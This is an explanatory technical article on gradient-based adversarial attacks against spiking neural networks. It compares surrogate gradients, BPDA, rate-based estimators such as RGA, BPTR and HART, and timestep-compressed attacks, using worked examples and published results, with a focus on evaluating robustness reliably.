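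The exact shape of the surrogate gradient seems to matter little for training. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with four curves and saw only small differences in accuracy. Width mattered more. When they tried rectangles with total widths from 0.1 to 10, a width of 2.5 worked best, and very narrow and very wide rectangles did worse.

This result may not hold for attacks, because the weights can adjust to the surrogate gradient during training but are fixed during an attack. An attacker also needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input rather than the weights.

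### One neuron, four steps

The neuron from the first section has a weight of 1, a leak factor of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a hard reset. With a constant input of x = 0.6, its potentials over four steps are 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 and 0.6, so it spikes once, at step three. The firing rate stays at 1/4 for every input from 0.533 up to 0.667, although at the lower end of this range the spike comes at step four. The true slope of the firing rate at 0.6 is therefore zero.

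For the surrogate slope, the attacker needs to know how much each potential changes with x. Without a gradient through the reset, the rule is

∂u[t]/∂x = 1 + 0.5·(1 − s[t−1])·∂u[t−1]/∂x,

which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1. The last value is 1 because the spike at step three cut the link to the earlier steps. With the triangle h = max(0, 1 − |u − 1|), the surrogate derivatives at the four potentials are 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6. The slope of the firing rate is then

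(0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.95 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 1) / 4 ≈ 1.05.

This is a sensible estimate. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the firing rate climbs from 0 to 1 in jumps, so its average slope is exactly 1. Other surrogates give other slopes:

| Surrogate | h at 0.6 | h at 0.9 | h at 1.05 | Slope of firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, total width 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rectangle, total width 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
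| Triangle, γ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Arctangent, α = 2 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Rectangle, total width 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.66 |

Four of the five surrogates give the same sign, and FGSM uses only the sign. Keeping the gradient through the reset lowers the triangle's slope from 1.05 to 0.78 but doesn't change its sign. The narrow rectangle covers only potentials from 0.99 to 1.01. None of the four potentials falls in that range, so the slope is zero and the attack leaves the input unchanged. More PGD steps don't help, since each one would compute the same zero.

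A correct sign doesn't guarantee a change in the output. The neuron doesn't fire more often until its input reaches 0.667, which is 17 levels above 0.6 on the 0–255 scale, so a budget of 8/255 is too small to change the output through a single pixel. In a first layer with 3 × 3 filters, however, each neuron sums 27 colour values. If its weights have an average size of 0.1, an attacker who moves all 27 values in the right direction shifts the sum by 27 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.085, which would be enough to cover the 0.067 needed.

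### Real spikes forward, smooth spikes backward

The attacker uses the surrogate only in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the neurons emit their actual 0-or-1 spikes, and the attacker computes the loss and checks the predicted class on the real network. Because of this check, a poor surrogate can make an attack miss adversarial examples, but it can't make the attack count an input that doesn't fool the network.

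Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described the general form of this trick, which they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a study of defences that appeared robust because their gradients were unusable. If a network contains an operation f with no useful derivative, the attacker finds a smooth function g that approximates f, runs f in the forward pass, and uses the derivative of g in the backward pass.

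Surrogate gradients are BPDA with the spike function as f and a smooth step as g. For the arctangent surrogate, the smooth step is

g(u) = 1/2 + arctan(π·α·d/2)/π,

and for the rectangle it is a straight ramp from 0 to 1.

The attacker uses g only in the backward pass. Using it in the forward pass too would make the whole network smooth, so the attacker would be attacking a different network. In the worked neuron, the potential of 0.9 at step two produces no spike, but a ramp of total width 1 would send 0.4 of a spike to the next layer. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both passes made their attacks much weaker on one defence and useless on another.

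Spiking networks are a hard case for BPDA because every neuron applies a step function at every time step, so errors in the approximation multiply along each path from the loss back to the pixels. In many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, the non-differentiable operation was a single processing step applied to the image.

### Vanishing or inaccurate gradients

A sharp surrogate is close to the true derivative, so it has the same main fault of being zero almost everywhere. A flat surrogate passes on plenty of gradient but gives weight to neurons that no permitted change to the input could make spike.

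A small example shows both problems. One input feeds two neurons, A and B, for a single time step, and each neuron has an input weight of 1 and a threshold of 1. A's potential is 0.2 and B's is 0.95. A spike from A lowers the loss by 3, and a spike from B raises the loss by 2. The attacker may change the input by up to 0.1. The best attack raises the input by 0.1, which brings A to only 0.3 but B to 1.05, so only B spikes and the loss rises by 2.

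| Surrogate | Gradient through A | Gradient through B | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, total width 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No movement |
| Rectangle, total width 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Raises the input, loss rises by 2 |
| Rectangle, total width 2 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Lowers the input, nothing changes |

The widest rectangle gives the wrong sign because it gives A the same weight as B, even though A is farther from spiking. The triangle and the arctangent from the worked neuron both give the correct sign here because they give A less weight.

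Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, turned this trade-off into a number. For a neuron at distance d from its threshold, they measure the degree of vanishing as the share of the surrogate's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does:

G(d) = ∫ h, taken from −|d| to |d| around the threshold.

G is 0 for a neuron exactly at the threshold and approaches 1 as the neuron's gradient vanishes. With the true derivative of the spike function, G is 1 at every potential except the threshold. For a neuron 0.4 below the threshold, G is 1 with the rectangle of total width 0.02, 0.64 with the triangle, 0.57 with the arctangent and 0.4 with the rectangle of total width 2.

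No single surrogate width suits every neuron, since some potentials lie close to the threshold and others far away. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues used an arctangent with the same α throughout a network, G varied widely between neurons. A sharper curve moved every neuron's G towards 1. This motivates surrogates that adapt to the network under attack.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* that the gradient was zero everywhere for some inputs, so it gave no direction for changing them. They restarted the attack by making random changes to the input.

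### How much the choice of surrogate matters

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* contains the clearest test. The team trained the same design, a spiking ResNet-18 with direct coding and four time steps, on CIFAR-10 with different surrogates. They then attacked each trained network with FGSM at 8/255, and varied the surrogate in the attack as well. The figures are attack success rates in percent, with the total widths of the rectangles:

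| Surrogate in training | Attack: rectangle, 1 | Attack: triangle | Attack: rectangle, 2 | Attack: rectangle, 4 | Attack: arctangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 1 | 29.25 | 38.41 | 44.50 | 50.73 | 65.35 |
| Triangle | 26.34 | 36.31 | 44.90 | 55.69 | 68.09 |
| Rectangle, 2 | 27.20 | 41.29 | 52.36 | 64.13 | 68.56 |
| Rectangle, 4 | 20.99 | 37.06 | 48.33 | 73.03 | 59.41 |
| Arctangent | 25.72 | 37.79 | 47.10 | 60.98 | 66.91 |

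Each row has one fixed set of weights, so the differences within a row come entirely from the attack. In the third row, where the training surrogate was the paper's "width 1" rectangle, the success rate ranges from 27% to 69%. The narrowest rectangle was the worst attack surrogate against all five networks. The arctangent was the best against four of them. On the other, which was trained with the widest rectangle, attacking with that same rectangle beat the arctangent by almost 14 points.

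Attacking with the same surrogate used in training, the natural default, is not reliable either. On the network trained with the narrowest rectangle, this attack succeeds 29.25% of the time, the lowest rate in that row. The network's clean accuracy is 94.58%, so if the success rate counts only images that it first classified correctly, a tester who kept the training surrogate would report a robust accuracy of about 67%, and one who switched to the arctangent would report about 33%.

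An attacker may not know which surrogate the network was trained with. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* points out that a trained network needs only its forward pass, so someone who extracts the weights from a chip finds no record of the surrogate. Given the results above, this is only a small obstacle. The attacker can try several surrogates and keep the best result for each image, as with random restarts.

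These are one-step results on undefended networks, and more steps can compensate for a mediocre surrogate. On the network in the third row, the training surrogate's success rate rose from 52.36% with FGSM to 99.81% with PGD at the same budget. The choice of surrogate still matters when the network is harder to attack. Against an adversarially trained version, PGD with the training surrogate succeeded on only 28.23% of images, and better gradient estimates more than doubled that rate.

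### Sparse gradients that look like robustness

Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, report surprisingly robust networks with no defence. Their largest spiking network, SEW-ResNet50, correctly classified 73.34% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 40.55% under seven-step PGD at 8/255. They used the arctangent surrogate with α = 2 and a coding scheme that weights spikes by time step.

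They attribute this to sparse input gradients, in which many entries are zero. Part of the sparsity comes from max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch and so sends a gradient back to that value alone. When they replaced it with average pooling, which sends a gradient to every value, accuracy under PGD fell by 7 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and clean accuracy rose by about 2 points.

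Luu and Luu argue that sparse gradients make a network harder to attack, and they checked the size of the gradients to rule out gradient masking. But they also acknowledge that unusable gradients may have influenced the results. If sparse gradients merely give PGD less information, the adversarial examples still exist and the attack fails to find them. Gradient size can't distinguish between these explanations, because a large gradient can point in a useless direction, as it did in the one-step training experiments of Tramèr and colleagues. The pooling experiment can't distinguish between them either, since it changed the network and the attacker's gradient together. Attacking the original network with several other surrogate gradients, or with a random search such as Square Attack, would be a much better test.

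### Attacks through a conventional twin

Before attackers took gradients through spikes, they could compute them on a conventional network instead. Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, copied the weights of a trained spiking network into a conventional network with the same layers. The conventional network has no time steps or spikes, so its gradient is easy to compute. They fed it the average of the random input spikes over time, ran FGSM or a similar attack on it, and tested the resulting images on the spiking network.

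The twin is a plausible substitute because a neuron's firing rate roughly follows its input, much as a ReLU unit's output does. In the worked neuron, a ReLU twin has a slope of 1 at an input of 0.6, close to the triangle's 1.05. But at an input of 0.3, the spiking neuron never fires in four steps because its potential reaches only 0.56, while the twin passes 0.3 to the next layer. The twin's later layers respond to activity that the spiking network doesn't have. Liang and colleagues also criticised the method for ignoring gradients through time.

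Sharmin and colleagues tested a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10. Under FGSM at 8/255, the conventionally trained network lost 27.8 points of accuracy. A spiking network trained directly with spikes lost 35.5 points, and one converted from a conventional network lost 43.5. Transfer attacks from twins did more damage to all the targets than transfer attacks from a conventionally trained network. For one targeted attack on the spike-trained network, raising ε from 8/255 to 64/255 increased the accuracy loss from 6% to 22% with images from the conventional network, and from 6% to 50% with images from a twin.

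They concluded that spiking networks produce stronger attacks, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The gradients came from two conventional networks that differed only in how their weights were trained, so none passed through a spike.

A year later, the group took gradients through the spiking network itself. In *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) ran the network for 100 or 200 time steps, used surrogates to carry the gradient back to the first layer's potentials, and summed the results over time. They then passed the sum back through the first layer's weights and took the sign of the result. One of their surrogates depended on the time since the neuron last spiked instead of on its potential, and it worked about as well as a simple linear one.

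In white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 using these gradients, spiking networks trained with surrogate gradients were 2 to 4.6 points more accurate than conventional ones, whereas in 2019 spiking networks had lost more accuracy than conventional networks. On CIFAR-100 the conventional network was still more accurate, which the team attributed to differences in the strength of the attacks. The two studies used different networks, so the new gradients may not explain the whole change since 2019. Still, the result of a white-box comparison between a spiking and a conventional network depends partly on how good the attacker's gradient estimate is.

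### The cost of unrolling

Computing one gradient through a network with T time steps takes T forward and T backward passes, so PGD with K steps and R restarts needs K × R × T of each. With ten PGD steps, five restarts and four time steps, that is 200 forward and 200 backward passes per image, compared with 50 of each for a conventional network of the same size. *Time Is All It Takes* (2026), which presents an attack that shifts the timing of spikes, identifies this pass through time as the part that takes the most computation across white-box attacks on spiking networks.

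Memory also grows in proportion to T. The backward pass needs the potential of every neuron at every time step, so the forward pass has to store them all. A first layer with 64 filters on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 neurons. At four bytes per potential, eight time steps of this layer alone take about 2 megabytes for one image, or 210 megabytes for a batch of 100. Additional PGD steps take more time but no more memory, because the program can discard the stored values after computing each gradient.

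Backpropagating with surrogate gradients still takes much less computation than trying out changes to the input and watching the output. Liang and colleagues calculate that attacks of the latter kind need at least one forward pass for every input value they test. That could mean 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image, whereas one backward pass estimates the gradient for all the values at once.

### The timestep-compressed attack

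Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Timestep-Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks through Timestep-Level Backpropagation*, asked how much of this computation an attacker can skip. They considered real-time attacks, such as altering a camera's images before they reach a classifier. At 30 images per second, the attacker has about 33 milliseconds per image, and most of the PGD attacks they timed took longer.

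They started with an experiment that removed the temporal terms from the chain rule and treated each time step as independent. On two network designs trained on CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 succeeded about as often as before. The worked neuron example may explain why. Without the link between steps, every ∂u[t]/∂x is 1, and the slope computed with the triangle surrogate falls from 1.05 to 0.76. This changes the gradient's size but not its sign, and FGSM uses only the sign.

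Wu and colleagues found that the temporal terms help in training, though not by much on still images. Dropping them lowered accuracy from 98.48% to 98.29% on MNIST and from 98.32% to 97.11% on a small pedestrian-detection dataset.

If the steps don't need each other's gradients, the attacker doesn't have to wait for the last one. The timestep-compressed attack works as follows:

1. Run the network for a short window, such as two time steps, and compute the gradient for that window alone.
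2. Move every pixel value by ε along the sign of the gradient, and clip the total change to the budget.
3. Continue with the next window, now using the changed image.
4. Stop when the cross-entropy losses of the windows add up to a set threshold, or when the time steps run out.

The attack makes several updates during a single run of the network, whereas FGSM makes one. Since each update is as large as the budget, the change to a value can only be −ε, 0 or +ε, unless the result is clipped to the pixel range.

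Gradients are weak in the first windows because all potentials start at zero and few neurons fire. To solve this, Kang and colleagues prepared starting potentials for each class in advance. They optimised these potentials to resemble those that real images produce and to push the network away from the correct answer, and limited them to between 0.2 and 0.5. In a test on one network with a single one-step window, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of CIFAR-10 images with this limit and 14.8% without it.

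In the best white-box case, the attack matched the success rate of the standard attacks in 56.6% less time. In the best transfer case, where the attacker knew the network's design but not its weights, it took 57.1% less time. It was no better than the existing attacks on an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. The method also works with gradients computed from firing rates. Kang and colleagues published the work in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

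The attack is useful for speed but provides little guidance on how to measure robustness. Kang and colleagues limited PGD to two steps of 8/255 each to keep the comparison fast, whereas a careful evaluation uses many more, smaller steps. The evidence that temporal gradients hardly matter also comes from one-step attacks on still images, where every time step receives the same input and the gradients at different time steps are likely to be similar. An attacker has more reason to keep the temporal gradients for event-camera recordings, where the input changes between time steps.

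## Gradients from firing rates

An attacker can also ignore the timing of spikes and use only firing rates. The attacker treats each neuron as a function from average input to firing rate, and differentiates that function. The backward pass runs once through the layers instead of once per time step, so it needs less memory than STBP. This method also gives stronger attacks on some networks but fails almost completely on others.

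### Shuffling the spikes

This shortcut makes sense only if spike timing has little effect on the output. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, tested this by randomly shuffling each neuron's output spikes across time steps. A neuron that spiked at steps one, two and five might now spike at steps three, four and eight. Shuffling preserves the neuron's spike count but removes the original timing, including any coincidence with other neurons' spikes.

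They shuffled networks that they had already trained, mostly on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, a common image classifier design. The accuracies are percentages, averaged over ten runs:

| Data | Training | Time steps | Leak factor | Reset | Accuracy | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Converted from a conventional network | 16 | 1 (no leak) | Soft | 93.25 | 93.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | STBP | 8 | 1 (no leak) | Soft | 92.75 | 92.09 |
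| CIFAR-10 | STBP | 8 | 1 (no leak) | Hard | 93.06 | 92.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | STBP | 8 | 0.9 | Hard | 93.03 | 92.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | STBP | 8 | 0.5 | Hard | 91.48 | 91.23 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | STBP | 10 | 0.9 | Hard | 77.00 | 75.40 |

CIFAR10-DVS is a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, which registers changes in brightness. The drop was still only 1.6 points on this dataset, even though timing could matter more there. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same property of spiking networks to design a training method that replaces detailed derivatives over time with averages.

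A random shuffle, however, is weak evidence about the worst possible reordering, just as random noise is weak evidence about FGSM. The attack in *Time Is All It Takes* only moves input spikes in time, keeping the number on each input line the same. It still succeeded more than 90% of the time on DVS-Gesture, a set of event-camera recordings of hand gestures, even when simple filters processed the recordings first. Gestures are defined by movement, so timing should matter more for them than for a still image. The shuffling experiment also measured predictions rather than gradients, and a network can make the same prediction after a shuffle even if the gradient of its loss depends on timing.

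### From average input to firing rate

Bu and colleagues built the Rate Gradient Approximation (RGA) attack on this result. Write r_l for the firing rates in layer l. The average input to that layer over all time steps is

Ī_l = W_l·r_(l−1) + b_l.

This is exact, because averaging the weighted spikes gives the same result as weighting the average. The approximation comes next. RGA treats each neuron's firing rate as a function f of its average input, which gives the chain rule

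∂L/∂r_(l−1) = W_lᵀ·(f′(Ī_l)·∂L/∂r_l),

where f′ multiplies each neuron's entry separately. Under direct coding, r_0 is the image itself, so the attacker applies this rule from the last layer to the first and then takes the sign. The forward pass still uses real spikes.

To find f, suppose a neuron with no leak receives the same input I at every step. Its potential grows by I each step, so it needs about V_th/I steps per spike. The firing rate is therefore roughly I/V_th, clipped to [0, 1]. The slope is 1/V_th for inputs between 0 and V_th, and zero elsewhere.

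Real inputs are not constant. A neuron with a threshold of 1, no leak and a hard reset might receive inputs of 3, 0, 0 and 3. It spikes twice in four steps, although its average input of 1.5 is above the threshold. The constant-input curve predicts a firing rate of 1 and a slope of zero, so no gradient would pass through this neuron. Bu and colleagues plotted average inputs and firing rates from a trained VGG-11 and found many such cases. They therefore stretched the ramp by a factor β:

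f′ = 1/(β·V_th) if 0 ≤ Ī ≤ β·V_th, and 0 otherwise.

They set β to 2, which halves the slope but keeps it above zero for inputs up to twice the threshold.

### Adding the leak

With a leak factor τ and a constant input I, the potential after n steps without a spike is

u[n] = I·(1 − τⁿ)/(1 − τ).

It never exceeds I/(1 − τ), so the neuron stays silent if I is below (1 − τ)·V_th. Above that level, it spikes when u[n] reaches the threshold, resets, and starts again. Solving for n gives the firing rate

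r = 1/⌈log_τ(1 − (1 − τ)·V_th/I)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of steps.

The neuron from the earlier examples, with τ = 0.5 and V_th = 1, spikes only if its input is above 0.5. At 0.6 the formula gives a spike every three steps, and at 0.67 a spike every two, as in the original example. The firing rate rises in steps as the input increases, so its slope is again zero almost everywhere. Removing the rounding from the formula doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting smooth curve is infinitely steep where the neuron begins to fire.

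RGA replaces this curve with two straight lines:

- f′ = γ if 0 ≤ Ī ≤ (1 − τ)·V_th.
- f′ = (1 − γ·(1 − τ)·V_th) / ((β + τ − 1)·V_th) if (1 − τ)·V_th < Ī ≤ β·V_th.
- f′ = 0 otherwise.

Here γ is a small slope for neurons that a constant input would leave silent, not the width of the triangle surrogate. Bu and colleagues set it to 0.2. For the example neuron, the slope is 0.2 up to an input of 0.5, then (1 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.6 up to an input of 2. At an input of 0.6, RGA therefore gives a slope of 0.6, compared with 1.05 for STBP with the triangle surrogate. With no leak, τ is 1, the first interval disappears, and the second slope becomes 1/(β·V_th) as before.

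With eight time steps, RGA stores an eighth as many values as STBP, because it needs only one average input per neuron.

### RGA against STBP

Bu and colleagues compared the two estimators on networks with direct coding and eight time steps (ten frames for CIFAR10-DVS). The table shows FGSM success rates in percent at a budget of 8/255 for the ordinary images and 0.02 for CIFAR10-DVS. In the transfer attacks, the attacker took the gradient from a different network.

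| Network and data | Leak factor | STBP, white-box | RGA, white-box | STBP, transfer | RGA, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91.71 | 93.63 | 77.77 | 79.65 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 89.91 | 94.41 | 73.45 | 77.28 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 86.28 | 93.74 | 68.03 | 73.26 |
| ResNet-17, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 84.24 | 92.93 | 67.11 | 80.11 |
| ResNet-17, CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 85.66 | 92.06 | 74.30 | 81.19 |
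| VGG-11, CIFAR10-DVS | 0.9 | 59.51 | 59.56 | 48.50 | 47.93 |

RGA did better on every network for still images. The first three rows also show how an estimator can create an apparent difference in robustness. The network without a leak seems about five points harder to attack than the one with a leak factor of 0.5 when the attack uses STBP, but the two are equally vulnerable when it uses RGA.

The two estimators differed much less under PGD with five steps of 2/255, because both succeeded on more than 99% of the still images in white-box attacks on these networks. In transfer attacks, RGA was 5.5 points better on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-17 but slightly worse on VGG-11 with a leak.

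Bu and colleagues also tried a time-extended attack, in which the attacker runs the network for two or three times as many steps when computing the gradient. The extra steps give a better estimate of each firing rate, and the test still uses the original number of steps. Doubling the steps raised RGA's FGSM success rate from 93.74% to 94.73% on the VGG-11 without a leak, while STBP's fell slightly. With random input spikes, where a longer run averages out more of the noise, RGA's rate rose more, from 58.03% to 60.53%. They concluded that the extension doesn't help STBP, but STBP also gained almost two points with random input spikes.

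### Backward pass through rate

An earlier and simpler version of the idea is backward pass through rate (BPTR), which Ding, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *SNN-RAT*, used for both attack and defence. They noted that without a leak, firing rates in neighbouring layers are related almost linearly. BPTR therefore replaces the derivative of one layer's firing rates with respect to the previous layer's by a constant:

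∂r_(l+1)/∂r_l ≈ 1/T,

with the weights applied as usual. Treating a step function as if it had a constant slope is called a straight-through estimator. The value of the constant doesn't affect a sign step. What BPTR lacks, compared with RGA, is a slope that depends on each neuron's input.

Ding and colleagues compared BPTR with STBP and with gradients from a conventional, non-spiking twin. They used a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 0.01. The figures are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images that each spiking network still classified correctly:

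| Network and attack | Conventional twin | BPTR | STBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FGSM | 54.34 | 10.59 | 12.78 |
| VGG-11, PGD | 37.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WideResNet-16, FGSM | 63.32 | 16.46 | 14.13 |
| WideResNet-16, PGD | 59.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BPTR is a far more effective attack than using gradients from the non-spiking twin network, probably because its loss and predictions come from the real spiking network. It is also roughly as effective as STBP, which took almost three times as long in the reported tests.

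These networks had no defence, however, and PGD breaks them with either estimator. On a VGG-11 that Ding and colleagues had trained to resist attack, PGD left 34.86% accuracy with BPTR and 21.16% with STBP. Testing with BPTR alone would have overstated that network's robustness by almost 14 percentage points.

### When equal inputs give different rates

RGA and BPTR both assume that the average input is enough to determine a neuron's response. Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, give a small counterexample. A neuron with a threshold of 1, no leak and a soft reset receives spikes from two others, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Each of the two spikes three times in six steps, never at the same time as the other, so the average input is always 0.5. The number of output spikes still depends on the order:

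| Order of inputs | Output spikes | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating, positive first | 3 | 0.50 |
| Three positive, then three negative | 4 | 0.67 |
| Three negative, then three positive | 2 | 0.33 |

For a soft reset and a threshold of 1, they derive the difference exactly. Write v[t] for the potential after any reset at step t, starting from zero, and leave out the constant b_l. Then

r_l = W_l·r_(l−1) − (v[T] + (1 − τ)·(v[1] + … + v[T−1]))/T.

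Without a leak, the correction depends only on the final potential v[T]. This potential is 0, −1 and 1 in the three cases, which gives the three firing rates in the table. The correction shrinks as T grows because the final potential is divided by T. With a leak, some potential is lost at every step, so the correction also depends on the potential at all earlier steps.

Hao and colleagues then estimated how much the ratio of firing rate to input varies among neurons with the same average input. Their measure is proportional to

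((T − 1)(1 − τ)² + 1)/T².

By this formula, a network with four steps and a leak factor of 0.5 retains seven times as much timing information as one with eight steps and no leak. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that potentials follow a uniform distribution, and the last part of its proof integrates a 1/x² term across zero, where the integral is infinite. The paper's experiments are consistent with the formula, since an FGSM attack based only on firing rates succeeded on 86.42% of CIFAR-10 images for the shorter, leaky network and 92.56% for the longer one without a leak.

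### HART

Their own attack, HART (hybrid adversarial attack based on rate and temporal information), keeps the single backward pass but lets each neuron's slope depend on its potentials over time. It works as follows:

1. Run the network forward with real spikes.
2. Drop the terms of the chain rule that link one time step to the next.
3. Average each neuron's gradient over time: ḡ_l = (1/T)·Σ_t h(u_l[t])·∂L/∂s_l[t], where h is the triangle surrogate.
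4. Send this average to every time step of the layer below: ∂L/∂s_(l−1)[t] = W_lᵀ·ḡ_l.

The right side of line 4 is the same for every t, so all of a neuron's spikes have the same gradient. Line 3 then reduces to that gradient times the average of h over the neuron's potentials. A program can compute this average during the forward pass, so the backward pass needs no loop over time.

The average of h takes the place of RGA's f′. For the leaky example neuron with an input of 0.6, it is about 0.76, the same slope that STBP gives without the links between time steps. In the three cases with equal average input, RGA always gives a slope of 0.5, but HART's slope depends on the order:

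| Order of inputs | RGA | HART, half-width 1 | HART, half-width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, positive first | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Three positive, then three negative | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Three negative, then three positive | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

A wider triangle makes the slopes more similar, so the attacker can adjust the triangle's half-width to control how much timing matters. Hao and colleagues tried several widths for each network and kept the best. Narrower triangles worked better on networks with a stronger leak.

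They compared HART with the other estimators on networks that had a leak factor of 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR10-DVS. The figures are white-box success rates in percent:

| Network and attack | Conventional twin | BPTR | STBP | RGA | HART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FGSM | 70.58 | 88.36 | 89.91 | 94.41 | 97.24 |
| VGG-11, PGD | 55.29 | 99.45 | 99.94 | 99.97 | 99.98 |
| VGG-11, adversarially trained, FGSM | 25.49 | 41.77 | 55.41 | 56.76 | 58.70 |
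| VGG-11, adversarially trained, PGD | 20.77 | 61.45 | 78.55 | 74.42 | 83.54 |
| CIFAR10-DVS network, PGD | 38.95 | 60.00 | 71.05 | 62.11 | 74.08 |

HART has the highest success rate in every row, while RGA has a lower rate than STBP in the last two. Timing therefore seems to matter more for the gradient than the shuffling experiment suggests, at least on harder targets. On CIFAR10-DVS, Hao and colleagues also tried an equal mixture of HART and STBP gradients and reported whichever result was better, so STBP may have contributed to HART's score there.

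The search over widths gave HART an advantage, but it doesn't explain most of the gain. Tuning STBP's triangle in the same way on the VGG-11 without a leak raised its FGSM success rate from 86.28% to 90.40%, still well below HART's 96.22%. At a budget of 2/255, HART's lead depended on the leak. On the same network without a leak, PGD succeeded on 65.58% of images with STBP, 65.26% with HART and 61.44% with RGA. With a leak factor of 0.5, it succeeded on 66.32% with STBP, 78.33% with HART and 62.08% with RGA.

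The time saved is also modest. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* timed PGD on a ResNet-18 with four time steps, one image at a time. The attack took 2.15 seconds with STBP, 2.08 with HART and 1.58 with RGA. The forward pass still has to run through every time step, whichever estimator the attacker uses.

### Where rate gradients fail

The same team's attack results do not support a fixed ranking of RGA, HART and STBP. On their undefended ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 succeeded 45.80% of the time with RGA, 46.72% with HART and 52.36% with STBP using the surrogate from training. STBP did better still with the arctangent surrogate, as in the earlier comparison of surrogates. On an adversarially trained version, STBP with the training surrogate was the weakest of the three, with PGD succeeding on 28.23% of images, compared with 46.50% for RGA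 and 59.56% for HART. A method that outperforms STBP may therefore do so only because the surrogate used for STBP was poorly chosen.

The number of steps may also affect how the attacks rank. Bu and colleagues used five PGD steps, and Hao and colleagues used five or ten. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran much longer attacks and found RGA weaker than STBP. They suggested that the earlier rankings reflected only how fast the loss rose at the start of the attack.

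RGA's clearest failure came on ImageNet. The target was a spiking transformer, a network that uses attention to combine information from different parts of an image, with 84.28% clean accuracy. These are the success rates in percent:

| Attack and budget | STBP | RGA | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 47.52 | 0.47 | 57.12 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 90.01 | 0.03 | 91.41 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 56.29 | 4.97 | 76.61 |
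| PGD, 8/255 | 99.89 | 2.84 | 99.98 |

With RGA, PGD was even less effective than FGSM, a typical sign of misleading gradients. This network would have looked almost immune if it had been evaluated only with RGA, but PGD with either of the other estimators fools it nearly every time.

The team gives no cause. Ignoring the links between time steps can't be the whole explanation, because HART ignores them too. The curve that maps input to firing rate is a more likely cause. RGA gives a slope of zero to any neuron whose average input is negative, even if that neuron sometimes spikes. For example, with a threshold of 1 and inputs of 1.2, −1, −1 and 0, a neuron spikes once in four steps, but its average input is −0.2. If this happens to many neurons in a deep network, little useful gradient reaches the image. Attention may add to the problem, because it multiplies spike signals, and the average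 of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. An error in adapting RGA to the transformer is also possible.

RGA and BPTR cannot be used with some neurons, such as the parallel spiking neuron. This neuron computes its potential at each step as a learned weighted sum of the inputs at several time steps, and it has no reset or fixed threshold. RGA derives its curve from the number of steps a neuron needs to rise from its reset to its threshold, so the curve cannot be derived for this neuron. BPTR requires firing rates in neighbouring layers to rise together almost linearly, but a parallel spiking neuron can have negative weights for some time steps, so a larger input can make it spike less often.

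STBP still works on parallel spiking neurons because each one compares a potential with a threshold, and a surrogate can replace the derivative of that comparison. HART also runs, but it drops the links between time steps, which carry part of the input's effect in this design. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of these neurons, Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 44% with HART and 78% with STBP.

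## Surrogates fitted to the network under attack

The surrogates covered so far have a fixed shape, regardless of the membrane potentials in the target network. Two newer methods fit the curve to the network. The potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) sets the curve's width from the spread of the membrane potentials. The adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG) gives every neuron its own curve for each time step and each image. Under attacks with ASSG, some adversarially trained spiking networks have proved much less robust than earlier attacks suggested.

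### What the training surrogate is for

An attacker can't tell from a deployed network which surrogate was used to train it. That surrogate is often a poor choice for attacks anyway, because it was chosen to produce accurate weights rather than accurate input gradients.

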